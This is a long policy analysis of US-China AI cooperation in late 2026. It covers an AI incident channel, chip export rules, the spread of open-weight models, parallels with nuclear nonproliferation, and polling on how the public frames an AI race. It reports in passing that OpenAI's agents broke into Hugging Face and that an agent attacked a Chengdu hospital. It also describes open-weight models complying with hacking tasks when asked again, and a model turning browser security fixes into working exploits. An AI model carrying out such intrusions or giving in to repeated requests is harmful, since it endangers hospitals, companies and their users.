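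The same day, Mint quotes Bessent as saying of the understanding on military AI that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI shouldn't act alone in "major military actions". The first promise would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the decision to start a campaign. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. The military understanding is broader than the 2024 nuclear promise but less firm. Both governments put the nuclear promise in writing, whereas VOA reports that no written statement from Shenzhen contains the military one. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

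### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel operate?

China's Commerce Ministry said in late September that Bessent and He had already held the first session of the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The American text also refers to a "next exchange", which implies an earlier one. However, Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the American administration considers the November talks the first. The two sides may disagree only about whether an AI discussion inside trade talks counts as a formal meeting.

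On November 21 the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that the two sides had confirmed another session for November 27. This is a single report of a plan, so it doesn't establish that the session took place.

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to create an incident channel, but it still wasn't operating three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and neither side announced anything there that changed this. For now, an American official who needed to warn Beijing about a runaway AI agent would have to rely on a personal contact.

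The Commerce Ministry's statement also places the dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Bessent and He know each other well and have their leaders' confidence, which probably helped them reach an agreement, but neither runs his country's cyber defences. The arrangement ties the dialogue to a trade truce that the two governments have extended only until January 10, 2027. If a tariff dispute ended the trade talks, the AI talks could end too. For that reason, a channel staffed by technicians and separate from the trade negotiations would be safer.

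### Secrecy and blame

Even with a well-designed channel, each government would have to reveal things it would rather hide. If Washington warned Beijing about the Chengdu hospital, Beijing would learn that an American company has an agent capable of the attack. Beijing would reveal which intrusions it can detect, and how quickly, by asking about them. Triolo thinks a channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

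At a Brookings event in October, Chan suggested that the two sides start with what he calls "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). They would share limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, instead of negotiating a detailed list of what each must disclose. For instance, they could discuss the Hugging Face break-in without revealing any secrets. This would be a sensible way to practise, but it wouldn't show whether either side would report something embarrassing that the other didn't already know.

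Companies have their own reasons to keep quiet. Bessent holds OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face attack, not "a group of agents". He is right about responsibility, but a company that expects punishment has a reason to consult its lawyers before telling the government. Chinese laboratories, which already worry about their reputation abroad, would be no more willing to report incidents. Governments could reduce this problem by penalising late reports more heavily than the accidents themselves, and by agreeing that a message through the channel is not an admission of liability. American aviation has partly followed this approach since the 1970s, giving pilots who promptly report their own mistakes some protection from penalties.

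Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that a notification system would be easy to set up but that the two governments might not use it effectively. He also pointed out that the plan leaves out the private sector. This is a serious gap, because a company's engineers would be the first to know about most AI accidents.

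Chris McGuire doubts that the relationship can produce much more than it did in September, but he thinks talking could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sisson expects no breakthrough either, but thinks a modest agreement could support later ones. A working channel would also give negotiators some of the data they need for arms control. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings event that the lack of such data is one reason arms control is the wrong model for AI at this stage.

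Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council complains that nobody has produced concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he told VOA. American and Chinese officials could begin by rehearsing something like the Chengdu case, with an AI company from each country taking part. They could hold the exercise at 6 a.m. Beijing time, without warning the duty officers, to measure how long it takes someone to answer.

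## Can rivals stop dangerous AI from spreading while one restricts the other's chips?

An incident channel can help a government find out whose AI agent broke into a hospital, but it can't take a dangerous model away from criminals who have already downloaded it. To keep such models from third parties, Washington and Beijing would have to cooperate on proliferation controls while the United States continues to withhold its best chips from China. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions on November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

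### The rule on rented chips

American rules already restricted exports of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had advised that selling computing power was not an export, because the seller sends the user no goods, software or technology.

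Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give restricted companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of computing power. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers outsiders who use the chips to train models for restricted companies. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

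The rule's main targets are Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), though an American official could also call it a proliferation control, since it makes it harder for North Korea to train a dangerous model. Its design fits the main purpose. Whether a customer needs a licence depends on where it has its headquarters and how much computing power it rents, not on whether it plans to attack anyone. A criminal gang based in Europe would not need a licence on either ground. Even a model with two trillion parameters takes up only about 2,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on 15 of Nvidia's H200 chips, and the gang could rent 50 times that many chips without reaching the limit.

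Washington would not welcome a Chinese rule that cut American companies off from rented computing, so by that test this is mostly a denial control. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that writes the American rules, was open about the purpose of earlier ones. It said its 2022 and 2023 controls restricted China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

China has drafted a measure that is just as ambiguous. In October 2026 its Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of very advanced models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists thresholds such as two trillion parameters or a place among the world's top ten. A ministry spokesperson cited the risk that non-state actors would attack critical infrastructure, a fear that Americans share. But according to The Straits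 Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), open-source exports could get automatic licences. A company might then have to apply for permission to send its weights to one foreign customer, but automatically get permission to publish them for everyone. Such a rule would do more to keep Chinese technology from foreign competitors than from criminals.

### Four routes out of the laboratory

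A dangerous capability spreads most easily when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can then no longer control the model. Refusals don't help much. When AISI tested DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task but usually complied when testers asked again. Both governments have reason to worry about the consequences. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

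A thief who copies the weights of an unpublished model gets the same freedom. Both governments want to keep criminals from stealing weights, but each might be glad to have the other's. They could cooperate on security against gangs and disloyal employees without expecting each other's spies to stop.

A developer can also copy a model without breaking in anywhere, through a method called distillation. It sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The copy is usually imperfect. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. The copy learns only from the answers collected, and American companies try to block answers that would help attackers. But those safeguards don't necessarily carry over to the copy, and Kimi K3 didn't refuse to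 help testers develop attacks.

American companies want to stop distillation, but Beijing has less reason to stop it while Chinese companies are mostly the ones learning from others' models. That could change as Chinese models become worth copying. In July 2026, Chinese officials and companies were already discussing tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

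The last route is rented computing, which lets people who don't own chips run a published model or train their own. Both governments would benefit if data centres checked whether customers were preparing attacks, but turning away ordinary Chinese companies benefits only Washington.

### How long does a lead protect anyone?

Closing these routes matters most after a closed model gains a dangerous ability and before an open-weight model matches it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates this lag with an index that combines many tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives an estimate for hacking alone, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a newer one.

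| Ability | Source | Period or date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking | AISI | Models released January–September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI got the lower end of its 2026 range from 70 short tasks. On these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released four months earlier. The upper end came from simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these attacks as a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts this comparison less because it used few networks, and none had active defenders.

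If the same lag applied to Mythos, which Anthropic announced on April 7, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between early August and early November. AISI warns that the lag may not hold for a jump as large as Mythos. But even the incident channel still wasn't operating in mid-November, after that window had closed. If the two governments had begun negotiating limits on open release only after Mythos was announced, and had taken as long as they have over the channel, the limits would have come too late.

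Limits that both countries agreed on before a breakthrough could give defenders much more time. Suppose both countries already required companies to test models before publishing the weights, and to wait six months if a model passed an agreed level of hacking ability. With a natural lag of four to seven months, defenders would have ten to thirteen months to prepare. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 lengthened a lag of that size by only about 7 to 12%.

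Defenders need the extra time partly because their own fixes give attackers clues. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Once a model's weights are public, governments can still ask data centres to watch for criminals running it, but this too will probably work only for a limited time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before. The finding concerns general ability, not hacking, but it suggests that checks on rented computing would become much less useful within about a year of a breakthrough. Governments would then have to rely mainly on better defences.

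### How enemies controlled nuclear exports

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while they were enemies. They completed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, when American soldiers were fighting a Soviet-armed enemy in Vietnam. One of the hardest disputes was over an American proposal for a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries, including West Germany. Moscow saw this as a step towards a German bomb. After Washington dropped the idea, the two governments agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons, and in August 1967 they presented identical drafts of the treaty.

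In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India hadn't signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In secret talks after the test, supplier countries drew up guidelines, finished in 1977, that listed materials and equipment they would export only if the buyer accepted inspections and promised not to make explosives. That August, Soviet officials told Washington about an apparent nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. American intelligence confirmed it, and pressure from several governments stopped the preparations.

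None of this required the Americans to share advanced technology with Moscow. The United States and its allies restricted sales to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. In 1977, the year the suppliers finished their guidelines, the Carter administration refused to let the company Control Data sell the Soviet Union one of its most powerful computers. Moscow resented the embargo but remained in the supplier group.

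The superpowers could keep these matters separate because new nuclear states threatened both of them, as criminals with a model such as Mythos would threaten both rivals today.

### Why software is harder to contain

Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, but a thief who copies an AI model's weights leaves the original in place, so its owner may never notice. Stolen weights are also easier to use than stolen nuclear designs. After the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, Pakistan still needed specialised equipment and years of work before it could build a bomb, whereas someone with stolen weights needs only a few rented chips to run the model.

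Private companies also hold most of the important AI models, so one company's release can defeat an agreement that all the others respect. The United States isn't well prepared to prevent such a release itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks apparently leaves out open models.

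China also gains more from open release than the Soviet Union did from exporting nuclear technology. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* notes that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March, was built on a DeepSeek model, and that Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's Qwen. West Germany is a closer nuclear parallel to China. In 1975 it agreed to sell Brazil the technology to enrich uranium and extract plutonium, and refused to cancel the deal when Washington objected. The supplier guidelines asked countries only to show restraint in such sales.

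Chinese companies have recently shown some restraint. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models would soon be capable enough to do real harm. These steps came after the government proposed its export controls, so the companies may have been anticipating the law as much as worrying about criminals. Alibaba can also earn more from a model that customers can't download.

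The Chinese government hasn't decided whether to restrict open models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that in a July speech Xi called for open source in one part and "security and controllability" in the next. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (Thorbecke) argues that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply of open models but is showing that it could. Whether Beijing restricts a model out of concern for safety or to protect a strategic asset matters little for keeping weapons from criminals, but it matters a lot if Washington wants to predict whether the restriction will last.

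### Should governments treat chips like uranium?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the best-known plan for AI nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They would deter rival superpowers with the threat of sabotage described earlier. Terrorists and small hostile states are harder to deter, so they would limit what those groups can obtain.

The proposed controls start with chips. Sellers would need licences that name the buyer, and buyers would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres and use cameras that reveal tampering. A chip could also estimate its location from how long signals take to reach it from several known places, and shut down if it is in the wrong country.

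Hendrycks and colleagues recommend securing model weights well enough to stop well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees, but not a superpower's spies. They think keeping out those spies would take years and drive away Chinese researchers, who make up a double-digit percentage of the research staff at most American AI companies. They also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. A company could still offer such a model to virologists after checking who they were. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be partly liable if someone used their models to cause serious harm.

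Hendrycks and colleagues believe China might help contain dangerous AI for its own protection. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure Russian nuclear material because neither country wanted terrorists to get it. They argue that by guarding its own chips as carefully, Washington could encourage Beijing to do the same.

The proposed chip controls would also help Washington deny chips to China. The proposal's own example of smuggling is a company in Singapore that sends chips on to China, not to terrorists. Beijing would therefore be helping to run a tracking system that Washington uses against Chinese buyers. Beijing is already suspicious of such systems. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had back doors.

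The comparison with uranium also fits building models better than using them. As evidence that chips matter, the paper cites a correlation of over 95% between a model's performance and the computing power used to train it. This is a good reason to think that chip limits will slow a country that trains its own models, but it is little evidence that they will hinder a terrorist who downloads a finished one. Chip controls therefore put more pressure on China than on terrorists, and the ban on publishing dangerous weights is better suited to a joint agreement than chip controls are.

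Some critics reject nonproliferation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is impractical because too many people can build capable models, and that trying to enforce it would concentrate AI in a few companies. They would rather strengthen defences against attacks. Open models can help. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, replies that a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its methods in a week.

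Hendrycks and colleagues concede that nonproliferation only gains time to build better defences, so the dispute is partly about whether a delay of a few months is worthwhile. It may be for hacking, because companies can fix a lot of software in that time. The case for limiting release is stronger for biological weapons, but a few months may not be enough. Developing and distributing vaccines could take longer than any delay the two governments are likely to agree on, so they would have to keep the most dangerous models private for much longer.

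### Denial and cooperation together

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the American chip rule on November 17, saying it went against what the two leaders had agreed and threatening countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports that the foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion". The rule was especially awkward for the AI talks because it came from the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of those talks, had reportedly pushed it through. His Chinese counterparts could reasonably wonder which of his safety concerns were really about keeping China behind.

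Restricting chips may also encourage the spread of dangerous AI that Washington fears. A company short of chips can't easily run its model for millions of foreign customers, but it can publish the weights and let customers use their own chips. Homeland Security News Wire argues that open release has worked well for Chinese companies under American restrictions. If so, tighter restrictions could lead to more open-weight models, some of them dangerous.

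Supporters of chip restrictions, such as Dario Amodei, think that a secure lead gives American companies time to be careful. A longer lead also gives everyone else more time to prepare before criminals get the same abilities. Kyle Chan suggested that confidence in the lead may have made Trump more willing to approve talks. The new rule didn't stop talks between the two leaders. On November 19, the day Washington formally issued it, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks, according to Global Times (2026).

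However, Xi lost nothing by saying so, and a country with too secure a lead has little reason to offer China anything. It is also unclear how much chip controls lengthen the lag. AISI estimates that open-weight models came closer to closed ones in hacking between 2025 and mid-2026, despite years of controls. Without the controls, they might have caught up faster.

The Cold War suggests that an embargo and joint nonproliferation can coexist if governments negotiate them separately. The American chip embargo probably rules out joint tracking of chips for now, since China would be helping to enforce the embargo against itself. But the embargo needn't rule out limits on publishing the weights of dangerous models. Such limits would be unusually easy to check, because a company can't publish a model secretly. If a Chinese company broke the rules, Americans could download the model and confirm the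 violation, though they couldn't undo the release.

China would probably want something in return for giving up foreign users. Under the new licensing system, Washington could let a Chinese company rent more chips abroad if the company kept its most dangerous weights private and checked who was using them. Rented chips would work better than exported ones because the data centre could cut off access if the company broke its promise.

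## Would voters and leaders accept the shared-hazard framing?

If Washington let Chinese companies rent more American chips in return for keeping their most dangerous models private, the president would have to defend the deal at home against opponents who would call it a gift to a rival. Whether voters would agree with those opponents depends partly on how politicians describe the danger, an effect researchers have tried to measure.

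### Three descriptions of an arms race

The most direct test dates from June 2018, when the polling firm YouGov questioned 2,000 American adults for Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Everyone read that leading analysts believed the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. A control group read nothing more, while three other groups of about 500 people each read one additional text:

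- The nationalist text called for more investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a leaked memo comparing China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk text warned that the two countries might hurry to deploy military AI they couldn't control, and quoted Elon Musk's prediction that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity text gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation and also thought researchers could use it for the good of the world.

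Respondents then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. The averages below leave out people who answered "I don't know".

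| Text | Agree on military investment | Average rating | Agree on cooperation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49.4% | 0.62 | 48.5% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 0.54 | 45.9% | 0.44 |
| War risk | 46.1% | 0.43 | 50.3% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 0.61 | 51.2% | 0.60 |

Only the war-risk text clearly changed people's views, and only about military investment. The online chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a 27% drop in agreement. This can't mean percentage points, because the share of people who agreed fell by only about three. It is probably the relative fall in the average rating, which works out to about 31% from the table. Even that exaggerates the effect. If the researchers had numbered the answers from 1 to 5 instead of −2 to +2, the same change would have been a fall of about 5%. Zhang and Dafoe describe the effect more fairly in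 their summary, where they write that the text "slightly decreases" support.

The war-risk text reduced people's enthusiasm for military AI but did not noticeably increase their enthusiasm for working with China. This is a problem for the shared-hazard framing, which is supposed to win support for joint measures as well as make racing less appealing.

It is also odd that the common-humanity text had no effect, since it contained the same warning. Hawking's hopeful ending may have reassured people, or the war-risk result may be partly due to chance. Three texts and two statements allow six comparisons with the control group. If none of the texts had an effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still look statistically significant about a quarter of the time.

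The nationalist text didn't increase support for military investment either, perhaps because all the participants had already read about an arms race. For the same reason, the experiment can't show what Americans would think if they hadn't been told they were in an arms race.

Respondents mostly didn't treat investment and cooperation as opposites. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.05, so knowing how someone rated one statement would barely help predict how they rated the other. YouGov also asked how likely the two countries were to cooperate on five AI problems. Respondents gave the highest average likelihood, 48%, to cooperation on making AI safe and consistent with human values.

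### A president with a strike order

A much smaller experiment, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, came closer to the case of a sudden breakthrough. Its 42 participants came from the Telegram channel of LessWrong, an online forum where people have discussed AI catastrophes for years. About half first imagined being president of the United States. In the scenario, their advisers said that a Chinese AI had begun rapidly improving itself, that China would soon give it control of military systems, and that Beijing was hiding what it was doing. The advisers unanimously recommended an immediate military strike.

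These participants first decided whether to authorise the strike, then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation in the next 100 years. The others gave only the estimates.

| US-China cooperation | Without the scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to develop new biological or chemical weapons with AI | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
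| A robust joint pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Moving most AI research into a joint project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher after the scenario, and a combined test gave a p-value of 0.040, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. However, 38% of those who read the scenario, or about eight people, authorised the strike.

These numbers are weak evidence. Even if the readers had been a random sample of some larger group, the share of that group willing to strike could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The readers also estimated what would happen, not what they wanted, so someone who predicted inspections might have expected them only after a terrible war. The scenario didn't offer the option of telephoning Beijing. Nobody asked the other half of the participants about a strike, so the experiment can't show that hearing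 about a breakthrough makes people more willing to attack.

The pilot illustrates a risk of trying to frighten the public into cooperation. A voter who believes that a Chinese breakthrough could kill everyone might conclude that the United States should bomb the data centre rather than negotiate.

### Polls with and without a trade-off

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,488 adults, found that 43% of Americans think it is extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in developing AI. Another 34% think it is somewhat important, and 22% think it is not too important or not important at all. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to consider it extremely or very important (54% to 34%), as are people aged 65 and over compared with those under 30 (56% to 26%).

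More Americans believe that China is ahead in AI (36%) than believe that the United States is (12%), although the United States leads on measures of general capability. People who already think China is ahead might not be very shocked by a Chinese breakthrough, but they might also readily believe a politician who said the United States was losing and had to catch up.

*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, reports more enthusiasm for racing. RAND asked 2,000 people in spring 2025 to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10. Thirty-seven percent chose 10, and 72% chose at least 6. The results were almost the same when RAND asked how worried respondents would be if China became the leader. RAND concluded that the public agrees with the White House that AI is a contest the country must win.

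That goes too far, because neither question involved giving anything up in return for leadership. Most people would probably also say it is important for their country to have the best hospitals. The headline figure also depends on which answers the pollster counts. If Pew had counted everyone who thought leadership was at least somewhat important, it could have reported 77% instead of 43%.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research in April 2026. Most preferred stricter rules even if these might cost the United States its lead. Republicans were less keen, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. In the firm's March 2025 survey, most voters wanted stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive, and most also wanted to preserve the American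 lead and slow China's progress.

The same voter could have given both the RAND and the Change Research answers, even though the two titles seem to conflict. Someone can think that leadership is very important and still rank it below safety. Change Research's wording also makes the downside of prioritizing safety sound mild, since voters only had to accept "potentially" losing a lead. Fewer voters would probably have chosen safety if the question had been about letting the Chinese military get ahead.

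Earlier polls suggest how much such details matter. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, compare two American polls about a six-month pause in developing the largest AI systems. In a YouGov poll, between 58% and 61% supported a pause, depending on the wording. Support was 51% in another organisation's poll, which said that "some" technology leaders had called for the pause, instead of more than a thousand. In China, the Center for Long-Term AI found that 27% of respondents wanted to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, while 91% supported a compulsory framework for ethics and safety. Support for safety measures seems to be higher when the question doesn't mention what would have to stop.

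A poll's sponsor can get the result it wants without falsifying answers, because it chooses the question and the headline. Change Research has worked mainly for Democratic candidates and progressive groups, which are more sympathetic to regulation. But a sponsor's interests only roughly predict what its poll will report. RAND has received money from a foundation that worries about catastrophic AI risk, yet it published the poll most useful to people who want to race.

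### Wanting safety without trusting China

A voter who wants OpenAI to test its models more carefully may still not trust China to test its own. Neither Pew nor Change Research asked about this in its poll, but a larger experiment comes closer. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, with at least 2,000 in each. Respondents compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people or promote innovation, whether governments or technology companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers measured how much each feature mattered by how often people chose proposals that had it.

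Across the seven countries, respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. This was roughly four times the effect of either of the other two features. American respondents had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but so slightly that the result could easily be due to chance.

Survey respondents in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international rules for AI. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental policy, where people's views often reflect their country's competitive position. Americans and Chinese may feel they have more to lose from sharing control of AI.

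Respondents in the experiment weren't told which countries would share the rules. An American who chose an international proposal might have had Britain and Japan in mind. So even a strong American preference for international regulation wouldn't have shown that voters were willing to rely on a promise from Beijing.

Some Americans seem willing to both restrict China and make agreements with it. Corvino and Li cite two polls from autumn 2023 by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. In one, 59% supported an agreement between the United States and China to ban AI in drone warfare, and 20% opposed it. In the other, 71% disapproved of Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China. The second result suggests that it would be much harder to win public support for a deal involving chips than for a mutual ban.

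Distrust of China can be a reason to want an agreement. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups to find out which messages about AI risk persuaded liberals and conservatives. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated its own companies, nothing would force China to do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

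Engagious's first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which didn't convince the conservatives. The second described the Hugging Face break-in, and participants who had dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation began to take it seriously. Most had not heard of the incident before. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, so the break-in may not explain all of the change in their views. Focus groups also can't show how many voters think this way.

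An American company's agents had also caused that incident, so a politician could use it to warn about AI without mentioning China. If a Chinese company's agents had broken into an American hospital, voters might have been just as frightened but more interested in punishing China than in cooperating with it.

Good evidence about Chinese opinion is scarce. In April 2024 Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, whose graduates often go on to influential jobs. Sixty-one percent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. This is weaker support for the shared-hazard framing than it looks, because a student who expected AI to be unsafe with or without cooperation would also have disagreed.

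The students were not especially frightened of AI. Eighty percent thought it would do more good than harm, and they ranked AI with the wrong goals last among possible causes of human extinction. More opposed a worldwide six-month pause (43%) than supported one (35%). The students had to give the researchers their WeChat IDs to be paid, and Corvino and Li warn that some may have given politically safe answers, particularly about cooperation, which the Chinese government officially supports.

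### How leaders turn a problem into a threat

Voters rarely choose how a rival's breakthrough is first described to them. Securitization theory, which political scientists associated with Copenhagen developed in the 1990s, explains how leaders use their power to choose that description. A leader declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, usually the nation. If the audience accepts the claim, the leader can do things that ordinary politics wouldn't allow, such as spending huge sums in secret. The theory focuses on whether people accept the claim, and that depends on more than whether the danger is real.

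A president who treats a Chinese AI breakthrough as a shared hazard rather than a competitive defeat has to tell Americans that the threat is the technology, not China. The idea that China is the threat is much more familiar, and the president already has an army and a budget for responding to threats from other countries.

The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why states so often fail to act on dangers to all of humanity, a problem he called "macrosecuritization failure". Lecavalier's (2023) tribute lists nuclear war, engineered pathogens and AI with the wrong goals among the dangers that concerned him. In the abstract of his 2022 University of Toronto dissertation, reproduced in the online memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argues that success or failure depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or compete. No world government can speak for humanity, so the great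 powers decide together whether to treat a danger as a matter of survival.

*Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) describes something similar in nuclear politics. Rival powers think about security in national terms, which justifies nuclear deterrence and makes it harder to argue for protecting civilisation as a whole. Lewis-Jones therefore wants the great powers to repair their relations and move towards common security.

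Supporters of the shared-hazard framing hope it will help rivals cooperate, but if Sears is right, leaders will adopt it only once the rivalry has eased.

But the problem is less serious for smaller dangers. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) is about threats that could at least cause civilisation to collapse. Criminals with a copy of Mythos would be less dangerous than that, and a leader wouldn't need to speak for humanity to act against them. The American president could promise to protect hospitals in Ohio while Xi promised to protect hospitals in Chengdu. Each would be defending his own country, much as the superpowers did when they cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A modest version of the framing is therefore easier to accept than one about human extinction, though it also gives leaders less reason to limit their own most advanced research.

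Calling AI a security threat could also backfire. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, summarises the fear that treating climate change this way would expand executive power, increase secrecy and weaken individual rights. *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* argues that this approach has already tied climate policy to national interests and made broad cooperation harder. Secrecy would be especially harmful with AI, because joint testing and incident reports require governments to disclose information. A president who persuaded the public that AI threatened national survival might put intelligence agencies in charge of AI policy, and they would probably be the least willing to share information with Beijing.

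In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether a policy built on Sears's idea would safeguard humanity or globalise power. People in other countries might reasonably ask the same about a deal in which Trump and Xi decided which AI models everyone else could download.

### Who profits from each story?

The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI stood to gain from such a war. According to Transformer, the company won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022, and the department's annual request for AI funding more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $1.8 billion.

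Companies have also used China to argue against regulation and for government funding. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave Americans behind their Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to oppose a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The website said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

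People can use the AI race to justify almost any policy. Anthropic says the United States must keep advanced chips from China to win, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Many people who talk about a race sincerely believe in it, but when companies with opposite interests both invoke it, that alone is little help in choosing between their policies.

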